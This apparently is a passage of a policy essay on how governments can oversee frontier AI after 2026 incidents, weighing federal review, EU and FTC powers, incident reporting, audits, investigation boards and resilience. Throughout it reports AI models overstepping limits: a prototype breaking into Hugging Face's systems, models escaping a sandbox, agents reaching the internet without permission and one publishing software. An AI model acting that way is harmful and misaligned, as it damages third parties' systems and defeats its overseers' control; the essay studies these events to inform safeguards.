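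Car safety can be measured in crashes per mile, but frontier models have no good equivalent of a mile. A billion harmless conversations are little evidence of what an agent will do when it has an impossible task and a way onto the internet. Developers also test their models on private computers, where outsiders can't see them misbehave.

### What can federal officials find out?

The federal review of new models is tied to their release, so officials would probably have missed the prototype that attacked Hugging Face even if they had carried out the review perfectly. To prevent such incidents, a government has to know what companies are testing internally. California takes a small step in this direction by requiring summaries of internal risks.

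Outsiders can't tell how good the federal government's tests are, because the National Security Agency's hacking test and the rules for the review are secret. A center in the Commerce Department has also tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the June order against Anthropic as arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The government's evaluation of the risk may have justified the order, but the public can't check that evaluation.

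Europe has the opposite problem, with broad, public powers but few people to use them. Since August, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. The unit in charge of this has 36 people, according to The Next Web. That is about the size of the FAA office that was supposed to oversee Boeing's 1,500 delegated employees.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can force companies to hand over evidence, which METR couldn't do. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded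 testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry could establish who at each company knew about the incidents and when.

The FTC is relying on a general law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is easiest to prove when a company has broken a public promise, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain dangers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. There is no evidence that fear of the FTC caused this. Still, punishing broken promises is a poor substitute for setting standards. The FTC also investigates after the fact, and it relies more on lawyers and economists than on AI engineers.

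### Would mandatory reports help?

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate early, or leave people exposed to serious danger if they wait. California's law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. But its reporting duty didn't cover the most informative incidents of 2026, and the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

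The simplest fix would be to cover any case in which a model enters someone else's computers without permission, even if no one is hurt and even if it happens during a test. OpenAI opposed the stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but after the Hugging Face attack it asked the state to toughen its current law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

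A badly defined reporting duty could send officials far more reports than they can read. When Anthropic searched its 481 million records, the first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and only a handful of those belonged to serious incidents. If companies had to report everything that looked suspicious, a search like that would give each member of Europe's 36-person unit about 250,000 records to read. Unauthorized entry is fairly easy to define, but it is much harder to define cases like the German wiki, where agents did something nobody wanted without causing measurable harm.

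States also have to decide who can read the reports. In California the public can't obtain them through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reports that they go to the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed, and that the state will start publishing summaries in 2027. Confidentiality can make people report more honestly, which is why American pilots have long been able to report near misses confidentially. But Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had announced its own, and a confidential report to the state would not have led Anthropic to find them. A state could publish the basic facts within days and keep the technical details private.

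### Who should audit and investigate?

California's current law doesn't require outside audits, although the vetoed bill would have. In September 2026 the state passed two laws on who may perform them. One sets criteria for approving independent auditors. The other creates a registry by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state AI laws. A software trade group objected that California was setting its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The objection is reasonable, since an auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety plan without knowing whether the plan would work.

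Auditors also need some protection from the companies they examine. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will have much the same incentives as the rating agencies and the cladding laboratory did. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fee on the industry. That wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because few people have the necessary skills, and those who do may hesitate to offend a company they hope to work for. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, an adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't discredit their work on the report.

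Cost is a smaller objection for the largest developers. METR estimates that its investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, a trivial amount for OpenAI but a serious expense for a ten-person start-up. Requiring such an audit of every developer would protect the biggest companies from new competitors, which may be one reason some of them favor the requirement. Limiting audits to frontier developers would avoid most of this problem.

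An accident investigation board would address a different weakness. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes, while the FAA certifies planes. The NTSB can demand evidence, and because it didn't approve the plane, it has no earlier decision to defend. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a voluntary version for AI, in which companies log incidents and independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. A board with legal powers could have examined the warning signs at OpenAI in May and the managers' response to them, both of which METR had to leave alone.

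Companies and officials may ignore a board that can only make recommendations, as Texas largely ignored advice to protect its power plants against cold. A full public account of an AI break-in might also teach attackers how to repeat it, so some findings would have to stay secret. The most basic limitation is that investigators need an accident to study. Investigation works well if small failures come before large ones, as they did in 2026, but offers no protection if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

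Reporting should probably come first, since auditors and investigators can't examine an incident that nobody has told them about.

### Limiting the damage

Some failures will escape every test and inspection, so the harm they can do also matters. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's dangers. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that changes in people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will set the pace of its effects. A hospital may take years to reorganize its work around a model that it could buy today.

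The incidents of 2026 support their case for resilience. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems before OpenAI knew about it, and a careful volunteer rejected the malicious code in the AISI case. After about an hour, automatic security checks removed the software that Mythos 5 had published. These defenses didn't require knowing which model was responsible or having its developer's cooperation, so they also work against open models, which no government can recall.

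Their argument about pace is less reassuring for attacks. A hospital has to train its staff and change its procedures before AI can improve its care, but an attacker doesn't need the hospital's cooperation. The Hugging Face break-in involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Organizations that change slowly will be slow to fix their defenses as well as to benefit from AI. AISI also warns that in several of its cases the attack failed narrowly, and only because a person was paying attention.

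Resilience against biological weapons depends on controlling physical materials. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still has to obtain the right genetic material, which many laboratories order from specialized companies. California now requires those companies to verify their customers and check their orders, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The law doesn't require anyone to predict what the next model can do. But a determined customer could still order from a supplier elsewhere that doesn't check.
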